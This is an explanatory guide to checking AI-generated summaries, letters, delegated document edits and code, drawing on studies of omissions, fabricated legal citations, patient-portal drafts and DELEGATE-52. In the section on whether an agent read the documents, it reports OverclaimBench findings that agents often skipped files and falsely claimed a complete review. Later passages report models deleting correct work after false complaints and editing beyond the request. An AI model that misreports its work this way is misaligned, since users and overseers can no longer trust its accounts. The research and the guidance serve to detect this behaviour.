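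In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians took about 11 minutes per document to look for omissions and edit the summary. At that pace, checking a sample of 50 takes more than nine hours. The clinicians found only half of the omissions even with the source at hand, so the sample will underestimate the omission rate. When software also marked likely omissions, the clinicians and the software together identified 79% of them, with no extra time. The clinicians themselves marked 60%, up from 50%, which could be chance.

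### Whether an agent read the documents at all

All these checks assume that the model had the whole source as input. An agent that summarises a folder chooses which files to open, and it may misreport what it read.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with a set of tasks called OverclaimBench (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed collections of 100 to 519 files and wrote a short brief on each collection. The five tasks included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next round of work. The researchers asked the models to report how they had scoped their review, and planted one to four defects in each collection.

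To measure what the agent had read, the researchers used the record of its tool calls, which shows exactly what text reached the model. They counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the record. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the record with what the agent had told the user.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
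|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and they misled the user about this in 80.4% of those runs. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Lack of space does not explain the skipped files, because every collection fitted into each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The security audit filled only 3.5% of the smallest window.

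Agents that reported skipping files missed the most defects, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete. The defect rates combine easy and hard tasks, so they do not show how much of the difference came from unread files.

Splitting the work among several agents helped only partly. In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are agents that take on part of a task. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%. The share of all runs that misled the user still fell, from about 46% to 30%.

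These rates probably overstate the problem for simpler work. The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have disadvantaged Anthropic's models. Several developers have since released newer models. But even if the rate were much lower, an agent's own account would be poor evidence of what it read.

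The logs are better evidence, and a short script can compare them with the list of files in the folder. The script should look for text from each file, since an agent can list a file's name without opening it. Counting the lines the agent read is better still, because in 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read fewer than half the lines.

A log does not show how the model interpreted the text. The agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached the model, and 1.8% of the time when some or all of that evidence was missing. In the proof task, some agents approved a faulty proof after restating the wrong step in its correct, familiar form, and the log for such a run would show nothing wrong.

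### When a summary can go unchecked

A summary doesn't need checking if its reader will open the source anyway. A manager with 12 job applications might use summaries to decide which to read first, and will notice any errors when reading the applications themselves. But the summary does need checking if the manager rejects someone based on it, because an omission could then decide the outcome.

Bedi and colleagues similarly suggest setting their software to allow more missed errors where a later reader still checks the source, and fewer where missing content would do more harm, as in a medication plan for a patient leaving hospital.

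A summary that becomes the record always needs checking, because later readers of minutes or a signed clinical note will treat it as what happened, and few will go back to the recording. The checks have to be finished before the organisation deletes the source. A clinic that deletes its recordings after 30 days has that long to check its notes, including the full reading of its sample. After that, a reviewer can still notice that a note contradicts itself, but can't tell that it leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned.

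## How assisted drafts go wrong and how to check them

Letters usually contain dates, sums, reference numbers and reasons, so a model that drafts one from a short brief tends to make up any that the brief leaves out. A reply to a customer may promise a refund within five working days because many such replies do. A funding bid may cite a survey that nobody carried out, and a letter to a patient may mention a test the patient never had. Many of these details are so local or obscure that the model has to guess them, and there is often no single document to check them all against.

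A draft can also leave out something that an expert would have raised unprompted. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research on model-written briefs by Harvey, a legal AI company. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Such a brief may lose the client money even if every case it cites is real.

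### Fabricated citations in court filings

Fabricated citations are the best-documented drafting error, because anyone can look up whether a case exists and judges record what they find. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two of the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

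That account comes from Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions from around the world. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. The total has risen quickly:

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
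| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The two 2025 figures come from *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025). The latest figure comes from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), which also reports that the number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had counted 117 in the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools.

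Some of that fall may disappear as he finds more cases from the recent quarters. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 earlier cases, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. He apparently found most of the other 254 later.

The evidence on models is also less encouraging than Charlotin's explanation suggests. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate of false citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a brief with 15 citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-5.1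 rate, compared with 17% at the GPT-4o rate. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so newer models may well do better.

Fabricated citations may still be rare among all filings. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective every year, even before ChatGPT. A few thousand fabricated cases would hardly show against that background, and the researchers acknowledge that it is very hard to tell them from human mistakes at this scale. But many imperfect citations still lead the reader to the right case, while a citation to an invented case cannot.

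Courts have become stricter since *Mata*. A New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing anyone before it. Her submissions cited non-existent cases, invented paragraphs of real judgments, and real cases that plainly contradicted her argument. The court's press release, *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), describes a duty to check every AI-generated reference and argument against an authoritative source.

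Looking up the case is only the start of that check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which lawyers admitted that they had used AI on a brief without verifying its citations. In the corrected version they filed, they had removed the quotation marks from the fabricated quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases. Hicks recommends a free lookup tool for finding fake cases, a careful reading of each real one, and a citator, which tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision. Only a lawyer who knows the client can spot a harmful concession.

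Software can do some of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and tested whether models with access to a legal database and web search could find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, found 62.8%, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Half of the excerpts contained an error, so on ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer, a larger share of flags would be wrong.

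Some false flags occurred because CourtListener, the main free database, lacks some real cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the genuine citations missing from it, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A person who finds nothing in one database should therefore try another before calling a citation fake.

Research papers and consultancy reports have the same problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. A KPMG report on AI also contained AI hallucinations, according to Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI...* (2026). Such documents usually have no opposing lawyer with a reason to check every reference, so errors may go unnoticed for longer.

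### Drafted replies to patients

Some health systems in the United States use a model to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through an online portal. The clinician can use, edit or ignore the draft. In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found 23 studies, most of which tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They conclude that the drafts were empathetic and about as good as replies by experts.

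Clinicians nevertheless used few of the drafts. In three pilots in working clinics, they used 12%, 17.5% and 20%, although the figure in one pilot later rose to 35.8%. Two studies also found no time savings. In one, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. In the other, time did not change, but clinicians reported less exhaustion. The most worrying result is that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death in a simulation with 100 invented messages to cancer doctors.

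Drafts often failed because they did not answer the patient. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, had two doctors assess 201 GPT-3.5 drafts from a pilot in 2023 and 2024. Among replies to general enquiries, 56 had a problem with the information they gave. Of these, 34 did not address what the patient needed to know, 21 misdescribed how the clinic worked and 11 were wrong (some had more than one problem). For such enquiries, the model received the patient's age, allergies and future appointments but no test results, so it had little basis for explaining a recent scan. Two of the six doctors in the pilot left early, and the other four voted against adopting the tool because checking and editing drafts added to their mental effort.

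Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, measured errors on a larger scale. They used 1,000 messages from Stanford Health Care to list 59 kinds of error, such as a wrong name in the greeting or a missed need for urgent care. An LLM judge then checked 1,570 other drafts against the list, using similar past messages and clinicians' replies for comparison.

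| Drafts | Number | Errors | Errors per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by clinicians | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
| Discarded | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |
| All | 1,570 | 1,025 | 0.65 |

The judge found errors in only 307 drafts, or about 20%, but those drafts averaged more than three errors each, which brought the average across all drafts to 0.65.

Clinicians evidently avoided many of the bad drafts, but they avoided some errors better than others. Incomplete answers, another patient's data, wrong names and a lack of empathy were all less frequent in the drafts they used. Missed escalations, where the patient needed more urgent care than the draft suggested, were 1.1 percentage points more frequent in those drafts. Failures to say what to do if symptoms got worse were more frequent by 0.4 points, and omitted alternative diagnoses by 0.3.

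A likely reason is that clinicians judge a draft by reading it next to the patient's message. They can easily spot a wrong name this way, but an omission is harder to notice. Suppose a patient asks how much ibuprofen to take for a sore calf after a long flight, and the draft gives the correct dose but doesn't mention a possible blood clot. The draft answers the question, so to notice the omission, the clinician has to think about the patient from scratch, which is hard to do with forty more messages waiting.

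This explanation is plausible, but the numbers behind it are small. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so any of these increases could come mostly or entirely from a single error. The judge was also unreliable. When a doctor reviewed 100 of the drafts, the judge had found only 58% of the errors the doctor identified, and more than half of the errors it reported did not match the doctor's. Since LLM judges are especially poor at detecting omissions, the true number of missed escalations may be higher.

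Chen and colleagues checked the drafts as the model wrote them, and clinicians may have corrected some before sending, so 0.27 is not the error rate in the messages they sent. Other researchers have planted errors in drafts to test whether doctors correct them when they choose to use the draft.

### Effects on the writer's opinions

A draft can also influence the person who signs it. Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues had people write with an AI assistant that favoured one side of an issue. The participants' views moved towards that side, and most participants did not notice the bias (AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023)). The team repeated the experiment on a different topic and got a similar result.

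In March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reported two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. People wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, some with an assistant that offered biased autocomplete suggestions. In a survey afterwards, those who had used the assistant expressed views closer to its position. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards did not reduce the shift.

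*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often started reading suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then developed whatever the suggestions contained. They still felt in full control because they could have changed any of it.

These results make the effect credible but leave its practical importance uncertain. The follow-up shared some researchers with the original study, so it is not an independent replication. The participants came from online panels and may not have cared much about their essays, and the views they expressed just after writing may not last. The researchers also deliberately biased the assistants. An ordinary assistant may push less consistently in one direction, though a user has no easy way to tell.

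People may also present opinions they did not supply as their own. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote a new paragraph from only the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the model's paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor.

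The editing rate stayed below 30% even when the model was given only the rating and had made up every reason in the paragraph. Most people left all of those reasons unchanged. Some may have agreed with the reasons once they read them, but that is still a problem for an organisation if the text is a manager's assessment of an employee, which should contain the manager's own reasons.

### Drafts that resemble one another

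When many people use the same model for similar requests, their texts probably become more alike. Limited evidence from patient messages suggests this. In the simulation with cancer doctors, the six doctors' replies became more consistent when they worked from AI drafts. Another study in the review by Hu and colleagues compared 58 exchanges and found that a GPT-4 system's replies varied less than clinicians' own replies and were more positive and more general.

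Consistency is often an advantage, since two patients who ask the same question should usually get the same advice. It does more harm when the reader needs to see differences, as with references for ten job applicants. Similar drafts also repeat errors. If a model's usual complaint reply includes an appeal period that the organisation does not offer, hundreds of customers may receive the same false promise. A repeated error is easy to correct everywhere once somebody has found it, but a reviewer who has read fifty nearly identical letters is likely to skim the next one.

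### Ways to guide a draft

An organisation can prevent some errors by limiting how much the model has to supply.

| Form of drafting | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation from a short brief | Mostly clumsy language | Invented facts and promises, missing warnings |
| Template with fields | Invented policies, unauthorised promises, forgotten standard warnings | A wrong name or date in a field, or a template that does not suit the case |
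| Drafting from supplied documents | Invention of facts that the documents contain | Misread passages, outdated documents, facts that no document gives |
| Suggestions on the user's own text | Most invented content, because the user wrote it first | The user's own errors and omissions, and edits that alter the meaning |

Templates remove the most errors, because staff approve the wording once and the model only chooses a template or fills in the fields. They work best for routine letters. The greatest danger is that an unusual case gets a standard letter, as when the housing association sends its usual promise of a repair to the tenant who owns the boiler.

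Giving the model source documents helps with letters that depend on particular facts, but the model can still misuse them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools built on retrieval still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, though those tools are now old. The reviewer should at least keep the source documents next to the draft, so that most claims take seconds to check.

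If the user writes a draft first and then asks for suggestions, the text keeps the user's own facts and reasons. The biased assistants in the experiments described above used autocomplete, which offers suggestions while the writer is still thinking. Asking for comments on a finished draft probably carries less risk of influence, but those experiments did not test this. The user should also compare the edited version with the original, because a model tidying "we hope to finish by May" may change it to "we will finish by May".

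For any of these forms, users can instruct the model to leave a marked gap wherever the brief lacks a fact. The model will not always do this, but each gap it leaves means one fewer invented detail to find.

### Checking a letter step by step

A reviewer who simply reads a draft tends to ask whether it sounds right, and it nearly always does. The following procedure makes the reviewer ask where each statement came from:

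1. Mark every claim that could be false, before looking anything up.
2. Trace each claim to the brief, a record or a policy, and delete it if there is no source.
3. Confirm every name and every commitment with a record or a person who has the authority to make it.
4. Put the draft aside, go back to the original request and ask what an expert would have told this recipient.

Suppose a plumber from the housing association has to postpone a visit. An officer types: "Tell Rahman the plumber can't come Tuesday. New visit Friday 9 to 12. Apologise." The model returns this letter:

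> Dear Mr Rahman,
>
> I am sorry that our plumber cannot visit on Tuesday because of staff illness. The plumber will now come on Friday between 9 am and noon and fix the leak during this visit. Under our Repairs Promise, we will credit £25 to your rent account within 14 days.
>
> Thank you for your patience.

The officer marks the claims and checks them:

| Claim | Where the officer checks | Result |
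|---|---|---|
| The tenant is Mr Rahman | Tenancy record | Wrong: she is Mrs Rahman |
| Tuesday's visit is off | Booking system | Correct |
| The reason is staff illness | Repairs team | Invented: the van broke down |
| The new visit is on Friday from 9 to 12 | Booking system | Correct |
| The plumber will fix the leak on Friday | Job sheet | Unauthorised promise: the visit is an inspection |
| The Repairs Promise pays £25 within 14 days | Compensation policy | Invented: no such scheme exists |

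Only the two claims from the brief are correct. The leak was a reasonable guess from the word "plumber", but the promise to fix it would have annoyed Mrs Rahman on Friday, and the £25 might have led to a complaint. After three steps, the officer has a short and accurate letter that apologises and gives the new time.

For the last step, the officer opens the tenant's original message, which the model never received. In it, Mrs Rahman wrote that water was dripping through the kitchen ceiling next to the light. Anyone with experience of repairs would tell her to leave the light off and treat the leak as an emergency. The letter was accurate, but it would have left her with water near live wiring until Friday. Checking its claims could not have revealed this error, which is the same kind as a missed escalation in a reply to a patient.

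The officer phones Mrs Rahman, arranges an emergency visit and then writes the letter again:

> Dear Mrs Rahman,
>
> As I said on the phone, please keep the kitchen light switched off and do not touch the fitting. An electrician and a plumber will come today between 2 pm and 4 pm to make the area safe and inspect the leak. If the leak gets worse before they arrive, please call our emergency line.
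>
> I am sorry that we had planned to leave this until Friday.

The new letter contains new commitments, so the officer confirms the time with the repairs team before sending it.

The last step, looking for what is missing, is the hardest to do well under time pressure because it is as open-ended for a person as for an LLM judge. For common kinds of letter, an experienced colleague can do much of this work in advance by listing what the letter should cover. A list for postponed repairs might include whether the fault is dangerous, whether anyone in the home is vulnerable, and what the tenant should do in the meantime. Officers can then check each item against the tenant's message, and the people who maintain the list can add to it whenever they learn of a gap from a complaint.

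## Documents handed over for repeated editing

An officer can read a whole short letter before sending it, but longer documents rarely get that much attention. A manager at the housing association might ask a model to sort a register of 400 homes by inspection date, split it by district a week later and then add a column for costs. Each time, the manager looks only at the part that was supposed to change. In delegated editing like this, a model changes a document over several steps without the user inspecting each change.

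The particular risk of repeated editing is that the model damages parts of the document nobody asked it to change. Those parts were correct before the edit, so people have little reason to reread them. Each new edit then starts from the damaged version.

A model can damage a document because it often edits by writing the whole text out again. To correct one date in a ten-page report, it has to reproduce everything else, and it may alter or drop any sentence. Saving the new copy can also erase other people's work. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a co-author who revises a section while an agent is changing the paper's title. The agent then saves its earlier copy of the whole file with the new title, and the co-author's revision disappears without any error message.

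### How DELEGATE-52 measures the damage

In April 2026 Microsoft Research published DELEGATE-52, a test of delegated editing with 310 work environments in 52 domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a document (typically 3,000 to 5,000 tokens), some irrelevant files and five to ten editing tasks.

Each editing task is paired with one that undoes it. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category and then merge the files back into a single ledger. If the edit would destroy information needed to undo it, such as the original order of the entries, the researchers tell the model to record that information in a separate file. A model that does both steps perfectly restores the original, so the researchers did not have to write a correct answer for every edit. They ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 steps, and started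 a new session for each step so that the model had no memory of earlier versions.

To score the result, software breaks the document into its parts, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, and compares them with those of the original. Changes to layout or style alone should not lower the score.

The researchers tested 19 models. After 20 steps, the best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost or altered about a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the only domain where most models preserved nearly everything. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports an average loss of under 1% for Python.

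For other kinds of document, the clearest comparison comes from single round trips by GPT 5.2:

| Category | Example | Content preserved after one round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | Satellite data | 97.3% |
| Code and configuration | Spreadsheets | 95.6% |
| Creative and media | Playlists | 94.4% |
| Structured records | Accounts | 91.5% |
| Everyday documents | Calendars | 89.9% |

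Models did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. They handled files describing molecules better than recipes, even though recipes are far more common on the web, so training data coverage alone would not predict this pattern. As discussed earlier, training against automatic tests could instead explain why models did well on Python. Models also did more damage when splitting, merging or classifying content than when making local changes to the text.

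### A few large failures

In DELEGATE-52, most of the damage came from large failures rather than a gradual build-up of small errors. Round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points accounted for 80% to 97% of each model's losses. Between these failures, documents often came through almost intact.

GPT 5.4 had such a failure in 13.9% of first round trips, and in 55.2% of runs by the twentieth step. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 6.5% and 38.1%. A small trial can therefore be misleading. If one document in seven suffers serious damage, someone who tries the model on three documents has about a 63% chance of seeing none.

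The kind of damage also changed as models improved. In weaker models such as GPT-4o, missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet it accounted for 22% to 27%, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. The stronger models' errors are harder to spot, because a reader is more likely to notice that a document has shrunk by a third than that its dates have changed.

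Longer documents fared worse. In a separate experiment on five domains, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 steps, but only 59.9% of documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant files also helped, raising GPT 5.4's final score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

### How errors add up over the steps

GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after the first round trip and 71.5% after the tenth. If each later round trip had preserved 94.3% of what remained, the final score would have been about 56% (0.943¹⁰).

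| Steps | If each round trip preserved 94.3% | GPT 5.4's actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 6 | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| 10 | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| 14 | 66.3% | 74.6% |
| 20 | 55.6% | 71.5% |

The losses shrank from 5.7 points in the first round trip to 0.6 in the last. The model started each step with no memory of the previous ones, so the decline cannot be due to it learning to edit more carefully.

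Part of the explanation is that the tasks repeat. Each document has five to ten tasks, so the later round trips mostly repeat edits the model has already made, and an edit that has already removed a document's footnotes cannot remove them again. When the researchers repeated a single task ten times, GPT 5.4 preserved about 87% of the content, compared with about 67% for varied tasks on the same documents.

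Averaging also makes the decline look slower. Suppose half of all documents are never damaged and the other half lose 11.4% of their remaining content in each round trip. The average after one round trip is again 94.3%. After ten it is 65%, because the undamaged half is still at 100%, although the other half has lost 70% of its content.

The gap between 56% and 71.5% shows that nobody can predict the damage after 20 steps from the damage after two. It does not show that documents become safe after enough edits. In a longer run of 100 steps, GPT 5.4's score was still falling at the end, when it stood at 58.7%. A user who keeps asking for new kinds of edit may see faster losses, since the longer run only repeated the old ones.

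### How far the results apply to real work

The 25% figure is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user will lose. Few people would ask a model to split a ledger by category and then put it back together, as the test does. Many of the test's edits also reorganise the whole document, while a real request may affect only one paragraph. Microsoft calls it a stress test and a diagnostic tool, and says it does not measure whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user.

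The reversal method can also hide errors because it measures each edit and its reversal together. A model that carries out only part of an edit has less to undo and may score well. An LLM judge rated the instruction as only partly carried out in about one step in six. The test instructions were also more precise than many real ones.

The study's test of tools is its most disputed part. The researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and all four did worse with them. GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The software developer Simon Willison objected, in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, that a model that reads a whole file and writes it back is still copying all of it. His criticism is fair for about half of GPT 5.4's edits, since the model rewrote files about as often as it changed them with code.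 The result is good evidence that adding basic tools is not enough, but weak evidence about products designed for careful editing.

The newest models tested date from March 2026 and have since had several successors. Scores had risen quickly until then, from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, which came 16 months later.

### Later models and better tools

Full coding agents still damage documents, even when making a single small edit. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, November 2026) tested six agents on changing the formatting of one object, such as a table or a heading, in real Word files. The agents could use Python and Word's programming interface. Software then checked whether anything else in the file had changed.

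| Agent and model | Files with no other change detected |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 90.6% |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.2 | 90.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 89.0% |
| Kimi CLI, Kimi K2.6 | 85.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 55.7% |

The unwanted changes included altered text and formatting that spread to unrelated objects. Some may have been trivial, because a single difference was enough to fail a file. If five such edits were independent, the rest of the file would stay unchanged through all of them 61% of the time with Opus 4.6 and 10% with GPT-5.5.

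Models also tend to do more than the user asked. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested them on repairing faulty programs for which the smallest fix was known. Many repaired the fault but also rewrote much of the surrounding code, so a model's success rate alone does not show how much unnecessary change it will make. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 made over four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7.

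Even a user's complaint can lead a model to damage correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how 14 models responded to false claims that their correct work contained an error. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged the reasons for keeping a security setting and then deleted it. On average, agents were more likely to damage work they had just finished and verified. A user who suspects an error should therefore confirm it before asking the model to fix it.

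The good results in Python show only that models can rearrange a program and restore it, which is easier than extending it over months. In Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, agents build up the same programs in stages, and GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3% of the stages under the strictest of three scoring rules.

### Limiting what the model can change

The simplest safeguard is to keep a copy of the original where the model cannot write to it and save a new version after every edit. Most of the damage comes from a few bad edits, so a user who notices one promptly can go back one version and lose little work.

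Giving the model less of the document also helps. If only section 4 needs editing, the user can paste in that section alone and put the result back by hand, so the other sections cannot change. Asking the model to leave them alone is less reliable, because the model may not follow the instruction.

Software can enforce such limits when the model needs to see the whole document. RevGuard checks every edit against a list of permitted files, a maximum number of changed lines and passages that must stay word for word. A change of title, for example, might be limited to one file and two lines, with the author's name left unchanged. The researchers planted faults during editing, such as a deleted citation, and counted how many reached the saved document. In 180 runs per method, 132 faults got through when the model's changes were applied unchecked, and none did with RevGuard's limits. Git, the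 standard version control system for software, let 123 through, because it looks for edits that conflict with each other and has no record of which edits the user wanted.

That perfect result covers only the kinds of fault the limits were designed to stop, in documents written in the typesetting language LaTeX and edited by small models. The limits also do not check whether a permitted edit is correct. In one run, a model was supposed to change a heading but instead changed the same phrase in a hidden comment, and the edit passed because it stayed within two lines.

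### Comparing versions

After each edit, the user should compare the new version with the previous one, using a word processor's comparison function or a "diff" program, which lists every difference between two files. The user should first check for changes outside the requested area, since there should be none. After the last edit, comparing the final version with the original can reveal unwanted changes that the earlier checks missed.

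Ordinary software is better than a language model at checking how editing has changed a document. GPT-5.4 rated how well documents in DELEGATE-52 had been preserved, but among those that had kept roughly their original length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the actual scores. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of Word files before and after a change, along with a checklist of possible differences, and it found only 35% of the differences.

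A diff is less useful after sorting or splitting, because every row has moved. For registers and other lists, the user can count the records and match them by reference number instead. Suppose the housing association's register comes back divided by district:

| Check | Original | After the edit | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 400 | 400 | No sign of a problem |
| Different reference numbers | 400 | 399 | One home is missing and another appears twice |
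| Total annual rent | £2,160,000 | £2,160,500 | The repeated home has a higher rent than the missing one |
| Inspection dates that match the original | 400 | 393 | Besides the missing home, six homes have a wrong date |

Counting the rows alone would have missed the errors in this register. Counting mainly catches deletions, while strong models more often alter what they keep, so comparing individual fields matters most. A spreadsheet formula or a short script can compare them in seconds. Better still, the user can ask the model for a script that sorts and splits the register, so that the model never retypes the rows. The script may contain a mistake, but the same four checks will often expose it.

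Some edits, such as a translation or a rewrite in plain English, change every sentence on purpose. A diff then marks the entire document and does not help the user find unintended changes. The result is in effect a new text based on the old one, so it needs the same checks as a summary. The user compares it with a list of the facts it must keep, and looks for statements that the original does not support.

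## How generated code goes wrong

Many familiar complaints about AI-written code are out of date. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test, contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of the issue and the project's code, then writes a patch (a set of code changes). It passes if the project's tests then succeed. In June, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 95% on this test and 80% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a score of 85% for that model's successor on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. The score drops to 79% if tasks in which another Claude model had to step in count as failures.

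Newer tests are harder. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 led Terminal-Bench 3.0, which covers business workflows, with a score of 43.5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September 2026 benchmark that gives agents up to 20 hours for tasks such as rewriting the version control system Git in another programming language.

Models are weaker where software cannot check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found models were better at coding than at tasks requiring judgment. The models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

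The remaining failures in code differ mainly in how long they can stay hidden. Programmers find out within seconds if a program doesn't run, and soon after if it fails a test. But code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing, or contain a security hole that nobody notices until an attack. Code that works but is badly organised may cause no trouble until somebody has to change it.

### Code that does not run

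Broken syntax and calls to functions that don't exist are most common where training data coverage is thin. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) gave four models the same exercises in different programming languages. On the hardest set, their success rates at the first attempt were:

| Languages | Success rate, depending on model and language |
|---|---|
| Python and Java | 59% to 89% |
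| Julia, Lua, R, Racket and Haskell | 27% to 84% |
| Languages absent from the training data | 0% to 1% |

The languages absent from the training data resemble mainstream ones in syntax and meaning, so the exercises themselves were not the obstacle. The ranges for the other two groups overlap considerably, perhaps because the less common languages are not very rare. *CangjieBench* (2026), a set of 248 tasks in the new language Cangjie, notes that Lua and R have long histories and still appear in training data. The bottom row is the better guide for a company with an in-house language. That row doesn't show whether coverage or training against tests matters more, because developers are unlikely to have trained models against tests in a language missing from their data.

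A private library causes a similar problem within a common language. The model may write fluent Python but has never seen the company's own functions. Public benchmarks can hardly measure this, because publishing the library would make it available for training. A team can measure it by requesting each test program twice, once with a public library and once with its own.

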